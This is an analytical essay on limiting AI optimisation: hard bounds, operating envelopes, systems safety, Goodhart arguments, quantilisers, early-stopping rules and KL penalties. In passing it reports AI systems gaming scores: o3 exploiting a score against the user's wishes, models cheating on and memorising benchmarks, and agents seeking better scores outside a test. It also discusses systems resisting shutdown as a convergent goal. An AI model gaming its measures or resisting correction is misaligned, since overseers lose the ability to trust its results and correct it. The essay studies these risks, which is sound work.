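A penalty above 80 would still have worked at the higher price. But to choose a large enough penalty, the designer has to know the most the system could gain by breaking the limit. This is hard to know when a search may find strategies nobody has thought of. The hard limit works however large the gain is.

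Penalties and limits differ less in practice, because some methods of constrained learning enforce a limit by raising a penalty until the system complies. A hard limit also depends on how well it is enforced. If the program wrongly predicts that a plan will peak at 195 °C, it will choose the plan and overheat the reactor. An independent switch that cuts the heating at 200 °C would not rely on that prediction.

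A bound is a value not to cross, unlike a target, which is a value to reach. A reactor at 150 °C is within an upper bound of 200 °C but would miss a target of 200 °C.

An average can hide a violation. If the program runs the reactor at 190 °C for nine days and at 230 °C on the tenth, the average is 194 °C. A reactor that bursts at 220 °C would burst on the tenth day, even though the average never went above 200 °C. Limiting an average or a total makes sense when harm builds up slowly, as with a worker's yearly dose of radiation, but it doesn't protect against harm that a single event can cause.

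Limits on probability have a similar weakness. A fleet that makes ten million journeys a year can have about ten collisions a year and still meet a bound of a one-in-a-million chance of collision per journey. The designer therefore has to specify whether the bound covers a journey, a vehicle's lifetime or the whole fleet.

### Ratings and operating conditions

Engineers relied on bounds long before anyone applied them to AI. A steel cable that breaks at 10 tonnes might have a rated load of 2 tonnes, which gives it a safety factor of five. The margin allows for wear, sudden jerks, weak batches of steel and mistakes about the load.

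To choose a sensible rating, engineers need to know how the equipment fails. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) gives the example of high-pressure steam engines, which often exploded in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers added safety devices, but these did not work because nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler. Leveson also points out that a stronger tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because the pressure is higher by then.

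For automated vehicles, the usual bound on conditions is the *operational design domain*. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

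A system's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions for which somebody has shown that it is safe. If designers intend a vehicle to work in rain but nobody has shown that it is safe in rain, then rain is outside its envelope. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers need to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If the developers cannot demonstrate enough safety, they may have to narrow the conditions.

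In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules should take effect in January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), manufacturers will need rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording to ensure "no unreasonable risk". This phrase sets an upper bound on risk but doesn't specify how much risk is unreasonable.

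### Constraints on a whole system

Leveson distinguishes a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry it out. A chemical plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not expose people nearby to toxins. The plant can achieve its mission without meeting this constraint. Leveson later notes in *Safety-III* (2026) that a plant can meet its daily quota while its pollution increases.

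She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers cannot establish it by checking each part separately. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a stray signal, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the limits on the separate parts did not guarantee the constraint that mattered, which was that the craft must not hit the surface with more than a certain force.

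A constraint can also forbid a combination of two conditions that are each harmless alone. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's example of a machine whose power must never be on while its access door is open. Engineers can run the power circuit through the door, so that opening it breaks the circuit, or they can use a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to cut the power. Leveson calls the first a *passive* control and the second an *active* one. The active control is more flexible but can fail in more ways. She also counts procedures, management and regulation as controls, since they can keep a system within its constraints.

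Constraints can conflict. The doors of an automated train must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but in an emergency they must open anywhere. The designers have to decide in advance which constraint takes priority and when.

Leveson's approach makes designers look for hazards that arise between components, but people still have to identify those hazards. If nobody thinks of one, no constraint will cover it, just as an objective leaves out any value its designer forgot.

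### Allowed states and recoverable states

A system can be within all its limits but already certain to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) illustrates this with an object that has limited braking power and is moving towards a wall. If its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, its highest safe speed d metres from the wall is √(2d) metres per second, which is 4 metres per second at 8 metres. An object travelling at 5 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop, so at 8 metres it has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

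A set of states is *control-invariant* if a system that starts inside it can be controlled so that it stays inside forever. Designers want the largest such set that contains no forbidden states. If wind or other disturbances can affect the system, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) requires the control to keep it inside the set under every disturbance the designers consider possible. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the largest set is hard to compute for nonlinear systems with limited controls.

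*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies the same idea to self-driving laboratories, where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. It defines the region where the laboratory may operate as

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}.

Here x describes the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions and materials, and each cᵢ represents one requirement. For a limit of 200 °C, cᵢ(x) would be the temperature minus 200. The *safety envelope* is the smaller region from which a controller can keep the laboratory inside C.

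In one of the paper's cases, an AI planner proposed adding all the catalyst for a reaction in a single dose. The reactor was within its limits and would still have been within them just after the dose. But a simulation predicted that the temperature would then climb to 300 °C, which was more than the cooling system could handle, so the safety software rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed the check. A rule that looked only at the current temperature would have approved the single dose. Because the 300 °C figure is a prediction, the case illustrates how the check works but is weak evidence of how many accidents it would prevent.

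*Safe-SDL* describes the envelope in words as the region where the system stays within its limits "under all permissible control actions", but its equations require only that *some* permissible action keeps it there, which is the usual definition. If every permissible action had to be safe, a car on a mountain road would be outside its envelope whenever the driver could steer over the edge. Under the usual definition, the car can be inside the envelope, but its safety depends on somebody choosing the right action in time. *Safe-SDL* uses a barrier function for this, a mathematical test that a controller uses to correct unsafe commands.

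### Wrong variables and used-up margins

A bound can also fail because it limits the wrong quantity. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed only that the valve had received power, so a rule about the valve's position would have appeared to be met.

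*Safe-SDL* describes a similar problem in an automated laboratory. An AI-directed synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The laboratory identified products by mass, so the system carried on and produced a complex mixture. The experiment failed, but nobody was injured. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement that could distinguish the two compounds.

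A limit on a measured quantity is therefore a limit on a proxy, and it can fail in the same ways as an objective. Optimisation makes this worse. If the reactor program scores higher at higher temperatures, a thermometer that reads too low lets it raise its score without exceeding the measured limit, so a strong search may favour plans that cause low readings.

An optimiser will also tend to operate right at a limit. If profit rises with temperature, the most profitable plan under a limit of 200 °C is to run the reactor at exactly 200 °C. Suppose the true temperature differs from the reading by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The reactor is then above the limit half the time at a reading of 200 °C, but only 0.6 per cent of the time at a reading of 195 °C. Designers can therefore set the working limit below the dangerous temperature, but this helps only while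 nobody uses the gap to run the reactor hotter.

People often use up such gaps. Leveson notes that air traffic controllers can handle more flights by letting aircraft fly closer together, which reduces the safety margin. Lecture notes from MIT (2009) attribute most major accidents to a slow drift of the whole system towards high risk. Leveson adds that years without an accident can encourage the drift, because people conclude that the risk has fallen. A clean record is evidence about the conditions it covers, as in the calculation with 2,995 samples, but it is little evidence about a system whose operators have since reduced the margin.

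## The argument that safety depends on knowing a system's limits

Engineers can rate a steel cable far below its breaking load because they have tested where such cables break. Some researchers argue that AI developers similarly need to know their systems' limits, and that raising a system's score cannot replace that knowledge.

1. Any objective that people can write down leaves out part of the intent.
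2. Under enough optimisation pressure, what the objective leaves out can outweigh what it includes.
3. The score does not show where this begins.
4. A rising score is therefore no evidence of safety beyond the range that people have tested. Safety requires separate knowledge of the system's limits, and a margin inside them.

Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue this most fully in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They add that training never quite produces a system that satisfies its objective, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs "a principled limit" on optimisation.

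### Errors in training

People often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximise their reward. Maier and colleagues call the general belief behind this, that a trained model satisfies its objective, the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. They argue that it is false in practice, because three errors separate the trained model from the ideal one. A network of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly (approximation error). Training uses a finite sample of situations instead of everything the model will meet (estimation error). And the search usually stops before it finds the best setting (optimisation error). If L is the average loss in real use, where lower is better, then

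L(trained model) − L(ideal model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Network | Loss in real use |
|---|---|
| The best possible, with no limit on size | 1.0 |
| The best of the chosen size | 1.2 |
| The one that fits the training data best | 1.5 |
| The one that training produces | 1.4 |

The approximation error is 0.2, the estimation error is 0.3 and the optimisation error is −0.1, for a total of 0.4. Maier and colleagues mistakenly state that none of the three can be negative. The optimisation error can be, because the network that fits the training data best may have learned chance patterns in the data, and a search that stops early can avoid some of them. The total cannot fall below zero and will almost never be exactly zero, so their main claim still holds.

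They consider estimation error the most important, because a finite sample in effect gives the model a different objective. For example, a vision model that has seen insects mainly against foliage may learn to treat foliage as part of what makes something an insect, and then fail to recognise an insect photographed elsewhere. Even a perfect objective would not prevent this misgeneralisation.

But training errors do not always make a system more dangerous. A badly trained CoastRunners program would never have found the lagoon loop. Maier and colleagues themselves propose limiting optimisation by stopping training early or using smaller models. Both methods work by keeping the system further from the maximum of its objective.

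### Is intent a single quantity?

On a mild reading of the first premise, the designer's intent is a definite quantity that is hard to write down, so longer specifications and more human feedback should bring the objective closer to it. On a strong reading, no such quantity exists for the objective to approach.

Maier and colleagues defend both. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, and people disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires. Even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. In experiments, people systematically break the rules their choices would have to follow for a utility function to represent them. One of those rules forbids cyclic preferences, which no assignment of numbers can reproduce. Maier and colleagues conclude that without a valid utility function, any approach based purely on maximisation is "ultimately bound to fail".

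The strong reading conflicts with the rest of the argument. The case that optimisation does harm relies on theorems about the tail of the goal and the tail of the proxy's error, and these theorems treat the goal as a number. If only the order of outcomes is meaningful, the tails have no meaning, because taking logarithms of a goal with a power-law tail makes the tail light without changing the order.

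Neth offers a version of the argument that assumes less. It starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that maximising a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. It adds the premise that this outcome is bad, and concludes that maximising the proxy is bad. Compactness does not support that premise, so Neth proposes two other conditions to support it.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best attainable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to a best state.
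- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every attainable state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Research may improve at first, but the staff have limited time, and eventually they publish many variations on the same paper. Actual Balance holds if a department whose papers had the least possible significance would be worse than the present one, no matter how many papers it published.

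Minimal Balance can hold when Actual Balance does not. In the earlier example with utility x + y, maximising x led to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. The best attainable state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance holds for a person who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but not for one who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The second person gains from the proxy but still ends up 2.4 short of the best state. Neth uses that shortfall to decide when a better objective is worth having. For this person, discovering and using the true utility function is worthwhile if doing so reduces their utility by less than 2.4.

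Actual Balance requires only an order of outcomes, and Neth notes that the order can have gaps. In fact, Actual Balance uses only comparisons with the present. Somebody whose preferences among three holiday destinations form a cycle can still judge that a future without clean water would be worse than today. The argument therefore still applies if a designer denies that intent is a single quantity.

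The weaker assumptions lead to a weaker result. Neth's argument concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the harm begins. Actual Balance is also a claim about every attainable state, including those nobody has imagined, and a large enough gain in what the proxy measures could make it false.

### Must the omission dominate?

The second premise is only that omissions *can* dominate, so benign cases do not refute it. Maier and colleagues go further, suggesting that for general-purpose AI, more optimisation plausibly lowers the expected value of the goal by default. They reason that a proxy for complex preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them.

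If every omitted dimension contributes a light-tailed error, the total error is light-tailed too, however many dimensions are omitted. But if the errors are independent, a single heavy-tailed one makes the total heavy-tailed, and more omissions mean more chances of including one. Heavy tails are therefore a reasonable worry, but not something to assume by default. When Kwa and colleagues examined the scores one reward model gave to ordinary text, they found a roughly normal distribution.

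A more hopeful objection is that more capable models understand people better. The CoastRunners program could not know that people wanted it to finish the race, whereas a current language model could work this out from a description of the game. If such a model acts on what it understands, it fills in gaps in the written objective, so they matter less. But in METR's experiment, o3 exploited the score even though it could tell that the user did not want this, which shows that understanding is not enough. Greater capability removes ignorance as a cause of failure, but not the reward for exploiting the score. The low hacking rates of some 2026 models suggest that developers can get models to act on their understanding more often, at least in familiar kinds of task.

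Maier and colleagues also argue that continued optimisation leads to an irreversible loss of control. This further claim relies on *convergent instrumental goals*, which are sub-goals that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Restricting a system or switching it off prevents some high-scoring behaviour, so strong optimisation would favour systems that resist. Developers cannot simply add a rule against such goals, because nobody has a formal definition of them to put in the objective, and training might not instil the rule anyway. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that other writers dispute whether such goals are inevitable.

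The case for limits does not depend on whether a program would resist being switched off. Engineers would want to keep it from overheating a reactor either way. Resistance would make mistakes more serious, because people could no longer count on correcting them.

### Can tests find the turning point?

The experiments by Gao and colleagues support the third premise if we consider only the proxy score, but the researchers found the turning point by measuring something else.

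Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They argue that no one can express the true goal in mathematics, so no one can determine the tail of the proxy's error either. This does not follow, because people can often judge results that they could not have specified. A teacher who has no formula for a good essay can still mark essays. Similarly, developers can ask people to examine a sample of a model's work at each stage of training.

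Neth describes a stopping rule in which a designer maximises the best available proxy, stops when things start to get worse, then looks for a better proxy and begins again. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not the whole utility function. The rule guarantees little, because things may get worse from the first step. Neth adds that the effects of optimisation may be delayed and that a decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster.

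Rare failures are harder to catch than gradual decline. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails at most once in a million steps, testers would need about 3 million independent samples without a failure. With a few hundred human judgements, testers may notice that a model's ordinary answers are getting worse, but they will almost certainly miss an action that causes a disaster once in a million tasks.

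An independent measure also loses its independence if models train on it. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that the company had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Models can also cheat on a test. In June, METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. However, Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

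### Limits need specifying too

The three premises support a slightly weaker conclusion than the one at the start. If a proxy has been reliable so far, a rising score is some evidence that the system is still improving, but not enough to establish safety. The premises also do not settle whether a developer should respond by setting limits or by improving the objective.

Limits are also difficult to specify. A temperature limit can be too high or apply to the wrong part of the reactor. A rule such as "do not deceive anyone" is no easier to turn into a formula than an objective. If people cannot fully specify what they want, they may not be able to fully specify what they want to prevent either.

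Defenders of limits can reply that a limit may need less information than a full objective because it can err on the side of caution. Suppose engineers have run a reactor between 150 and 180 °C for years without trouble. They can confine the program to that range without knowing whether the reactor would burst at 200 °C or at 300 °C, and without deciding how much extra profit would justify faster wear at 190 °C. If they let the program choose any temperature, their objective would have to account correctly for both the risk of bursting and the trade-off between profit and wear. A strong search may settle on any temperature whose value the objective overstates, including one that would destroy the reactor. If the engineers set the range too cautiously, the company would lose some profit.

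At the extreme, a designer can forbid every action without any information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues' untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, is roughly as safe and as useless as a system restricted in this way. Starting from that point, the designer has to supply information only about which actions to permit.

The reply is convincing for the reactor, because its safety depends on a few measurable quantities and it can do useful work within a familiar range. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose agent, which constantly meets new situations. No single scale separates such an agent's familiar actions from its unfamiliar ones, and several familiar commands can combine into something nobody has tried. Even in the reactor, the program still maximises a proxy within the limit, so a cap on temperature will not stop it from dumping waste in a river to save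 money.

Maier and colleagues propose limiting the optimisation itself, so that a designer does not have to describe forbidden outcomes and only has to choose an amount of training or a size of model. They suggest leaving a safety margin but give no method for setting it. Their third premise makes it hard to see how there could be one, because if the breaking point cannot be known in advance, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit comes before it.

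The argument works better if its third premise claims less. A developer can set a margin without knowing where a system fails, by staying below a level of optimisation at which independent checks found the results acceptable. The case for limits therefore depends on the independent measurements that Maier and colleagues are so pessimistic about. It also has the same weaknesses as those measurements, since a margin based on a few hundred judgements offers little protection against a one-in-a-million failure.

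### The model and the system around it

Safety may depend on the limits of the whole system in which a model is used, rather than those of the model alone. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticises the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical fixes to models. He builds on Leveson's view that safety belongs to a whole system, and concludes that an AI model cannot be safe in isolation because its effects depend on who uses it, for what purpose and with what protection against its mistakes.

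Dobbe's main complaint is that people confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component can be dangerous, as when somebody uses accurate facial recognition to persecute a group. Safe systems can also include unreliable components. Aviation, for example, can use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Designers should therefore start with what must not happen in a particular setting and derive the model's requirements from that.

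A model meant for every setting has no such starting point, which is why Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He also cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has few physical constraints, so its designers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should do or even what it should not. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse.

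The forecasting example also shows that knowledge of limits still matters at the level of the system. Pilots prepare for bad forecasts because they know that forecasts fail. Tests of a model alone are also more informative than Dobbe's slogan suggests. For instance, a tendency to tamper with scoring programs would be a problem in many settings, and a developer can discover it before choosing a setting. Dobbe's own method ends in requirements for the model, and somebody has to test whether the model meets them.

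In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) oppose defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. An engineering-based definition would exclude, for example, proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power. They fear that such work would lose priority and that the people who do it would lose their say in policy.

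This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not object to using engineering methods and describe research on misspecified rewards as a form of hazard analysis, while Dobbe wants more attention to organisations and people. But they also hold that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, which counts against the comparison with a steel cable. A margin that allows for wear and weak batches of steel may be far too small for a system that, unlike a cable, searches for ways around its limits. The nearest experience is probably in computer security, where engineers have long had to plan for intelligent attackers.

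### Simpler measures and narrower domains

One can also argue for limits without predicting that AI will escape human control. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would do so. He wrote the article after the Hugging Face incident, and newspapers published it in September and October 2026. He blames training that relentlessly optimises imperfect measures, such as user approval and the rate of completed tasks.

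Acemoglu's proposed mechanism is that companies train a model for coding, then for legal work, then for mathematics, adjusting the whole network each time. Each round adds a capability but may distort the model's other behaviour in unforeseeable ways. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering and brakes. He presents the mechanism as a suspicion, because the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure, and the article contains no experiment that tests it.

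He recommends simpler measures, which he expects to be harder to game. Above all, he recommends building each application for one domain and calibrating its measures for that domain. If a company optimises a model for legal work and uses it for nothing else, the model's attempts to score well should not cause wider problems.

The advice about simplicity is doubtful. A simple measure has fewer loopholes in its software, but it also leaves out more of the designer's intent. The CoastRunners score was simple, and so was the Soviet target for the weight of nails. The advice about restricting domains is better, because a system can only damage what it can affect. But a narrow task is not enough to limit a system's effects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a narrow task and a narrow measure of success, and they looked for a better score outside the test. A legal assistant that can send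 emails and run programs could do the same, so the restriction has to cover the system's access as well as its purpose.

### The cost of caution

The gain lost by leaving a safety margin depends on the shape of the curve near its peak. If the peak is smooth, even a large margin loses little. With the invented values used earlier for Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at 1 with about 150 answers. A cautious developer who stopped at 25 answers would still gain 0.94, and one who stopped at 10 would gain 0.83.

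Stopping optimisation early loses more value when there is no peak in true value, as with a proxy whose only fault is normally distributed noise. A developer who cannot tell whether there is a peak has to weigh that loss against the damage from going too far.

The drawbacks of limits on use are harder to calculate. Replying to Acemoglu's proposal in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans objects that "walls on use" would prevent experimentation and leave discovery in the hands of a few. He argues that most current uses of AI would not exist if companies or governments had required such walls from the start. He would rather manage harms after they occur, as societies do with the harms that people cause. Gans offers no measurements, and he admits to a bias because he expects such rules would forbid a start-up he mentions.

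His point about experiments also applies to safety. Developers learn where a system fails partly by using it in new conditions, so a rule that forbids all new conditions also stops them from learning how far they could safely relax the rule. But managing harm afterwards works only if people notice the harm and can undo it. A law firm can correct a badly drafted contract if somebody spots the mistake in time, but nobody can undo a reactor explosion or the loss of control that Maier and colleagues fear. The case for a wide margin is therefore much stronger for systems that can do permanent damage than for those whose mistakes people can find and reverse.

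## Limiting how hard the objective is pursued

Maier and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation but give no method for setting the limit. The simplest of several methods proposed by other researchers is *satisficing*, in which a system looks for any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, instead of the plan with the highest score.

### Satisficing

Suppose a company tells a trading program to earn at least 8 per cent a year. The program can do this by researching companies carefully and buying good shares, or by betting on a market crash and then causing one. Both plans meet the target, and the instruction gives the program no reason to prefer the first.

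A satisficer may even have a reason to choose an extreme plan. If the threshold applies to the probability of success, such as a 99.9999 per cent chance of earning 8 per cent, the program can raise that probability by preventing people from interfering. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a satisficer might also build a separate program that maximises the score, because maximising is an extremely effective way to pass a threshold.

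A satisficer that chooses at random among the acceptable plans can still pick an extreme one, because a high threshold can leave mostly extreme plans to choose from. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem about strict selection could describe such a satisficer. With heavy-tailed errors, a satisficer with a very high threshold may then achieve no more of the goal than one with no threshold.

### Quantilisers

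In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, published a method called the *quantiliser*, which also takes into account how unusual a plan is.

1. The designer chooses a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar way of behaving. For example, it could describe how often human traders take each action.
2. The system ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has passed have a combined base probability of q, such as 0.01.
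4. It picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If P(a) is the base probability of an action a, the quantiliser takes a with probability P(a)/q when a is above the cut, and never when it is below. An action at the cut gets the remaining probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers ties.

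Here is the trading example with invented figures and q = 0.01.

| Plan | Expected return | Human traders | Maximiser | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and profit from it | 500% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Always | 1 in 10,000 |
| Research companies carefully | 8% | 15% | Never | 99.99% |
| Buy an index fund | 5% | 45% | Never | Never |
| Keep the money in the bank | 1% | 40% | Never | Never |

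The crash is a hundred times as likely as with human traders, but no more than that. The same limit applies to every action, and it leads to a guarantee about harm. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, which is zero or more, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes a. Since Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q,

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the base).

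The designer doesn't need to know c, or even which actions are harmful. If the base behaviour rarely causes harm, the quantiliser will rarely cause harm too.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit, as *When to use quantilization* recounts. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, the way to maximise the expected score is to raise actions to that limit, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities add up to 1.

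Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, has a similar guarantee. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drafts, so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single draft.

The guarantee covers only harms. If the base behaviour also has benefits that the score leaves out, a quantiliser can lose them completely. For example, if money in the bank helps local firms borrow, the program in the table never provides that help.

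Reducing q raises the upper bound on harm much faster than it raises the score. The next table assumes that scores follow a normal curve under the base distribution.

| q | Limit on expected harm | Average score, in standard deviations above the base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times the base | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 times the base | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times the base | 3.37 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times the base | 3.96 |

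### The choice of base and repeated decisions

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system for curing cancer that could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. A quantiliser probably avoids this plan if the base distribution gives such bizarre plans a low probability. But a designer who gave every possible plan equal probability would lose that protection, because bizarre plans would be as likely as ordinary ones.

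A base learned from human records can also be wrong about rare actions. If a program estimates that traders cause crashes once in 1,000 times instead of once in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes a crash in 10 per cent of cases. Ordinary behaviour may also be dangerous. Taylor found that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

This limit blocks brilliant ideas as well as bizarre harms. For example, a quantiliser based on human play would have been unlikely to make AlphaGo's move 37.

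Repeated use weakens the guarantee. A program that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one, compared with 1 per cent for human traders making as many decisions.

The increase is far greater if the harm needs several unusual steps in a row. Suppose a harmful scheme takes ten steps, and at each point a person takes the necessary step one time in ten, so people complete the scheme once in 10 billion attempts. If every step scores well, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately completes it every time. Each choice stays within the limit of ten times the human probability, but over ten steps those factors multiply to 10 billion.

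A designer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once, to whole ten-step plans, which caps the scheme's probability at one in a billion. But the designer then needs a base distribution over complete plans, and the system gives up much of the possible gain because it can select only once instead of ten times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, with an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. It assumes that harms are independent, which would not hold for a scheme whose steps are harmful only in combination.

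### Stopping before the true reward falls

A quantiliser limits how far a system moves from familiar behaviour, regardless of the quality of its score. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use an estimate of the proxy's quality to decide when to stop training.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. There is an angle between the direction of the proxy reward and that of the true reward.

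Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the shape, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, a policy starts in the centre of a square room with walls 1 metre long. The proxy points 20 degrees north of east and the true reward points 10 degrees south of east, so the angle between them is 30 degrees. The policy first moves to the east wall, and both rewards rise. It then slides north along the wall, where each metre raises the proxy by 0.34 and lowers the true reward by 0.17.

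The designer does not know the true direction but assumes that it is within some angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy's direction has length 1, the rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ.

To see why, suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The proxy gains cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward may point up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ to the movement, and it falls if that angle is more than 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. In the room, sin 30° is 0.5 and the gain along the wall is only 0.34, so training stops at the wall. (The paper's pseudocode appears to print the inequality the wrong way round.)

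Stopping there prevents a loss of about 0.06. But the true reward could have pointed 50 degrees north of east, which is also 30 degrees from the proxy. In that case, sliding to the end of the wall would have gained 0.24. The rule has to stop in both cases because its inputs are the same in each.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this matters in small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They mixed randomly chosen rewards to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. This figure includes even tiny falls, and random rewards may differ from the true goal in different ways from the rewards designers write.

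With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell, but on average 10 to 44 per cent of the reward was lost, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In about four fifths of cases, the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule, so stopping early could only lose reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

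The guarantee depends on the assumed angle. Training stops too soon if the designer assumes too large an angle, but the result can be as bad as with no rule if the angle is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also suggest that a system could request more information about the reward when it reaches the stopping point, instead of giving up further gains.

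### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models usually penalise distance instead of stopping at a fixed point. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to maximise

E[U(π)] − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Here U is the reward model's score, π₀ is the language model before this stage, and β sets how strongly moving away from π₀ is penalised. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's answers x. The penalty keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. This is useful because, in Gao and colleagues' curves, the gold score fell once the divergence became too large. Marklund and colleagues used the same penalty in their Goldilocks theorem.

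But because of the logarithm, doing something rare much more often can add little to the KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can have a KL divergence from its base of up to log 100, or 4.6. If the designer instead allowed the trading program any behaviour with a divergence of at most 4.6, the program could cause the crash 38 per cent of the time.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Such a policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time, but occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score.

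A policy that scores above t once in every t answers adds about 1 or more to its average score, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence from the base policy that this requires when the base policy's chance of scoring above t is e^−t (light tail) or t^−2.5 (heavy tail).

| Level t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
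| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.00002 |

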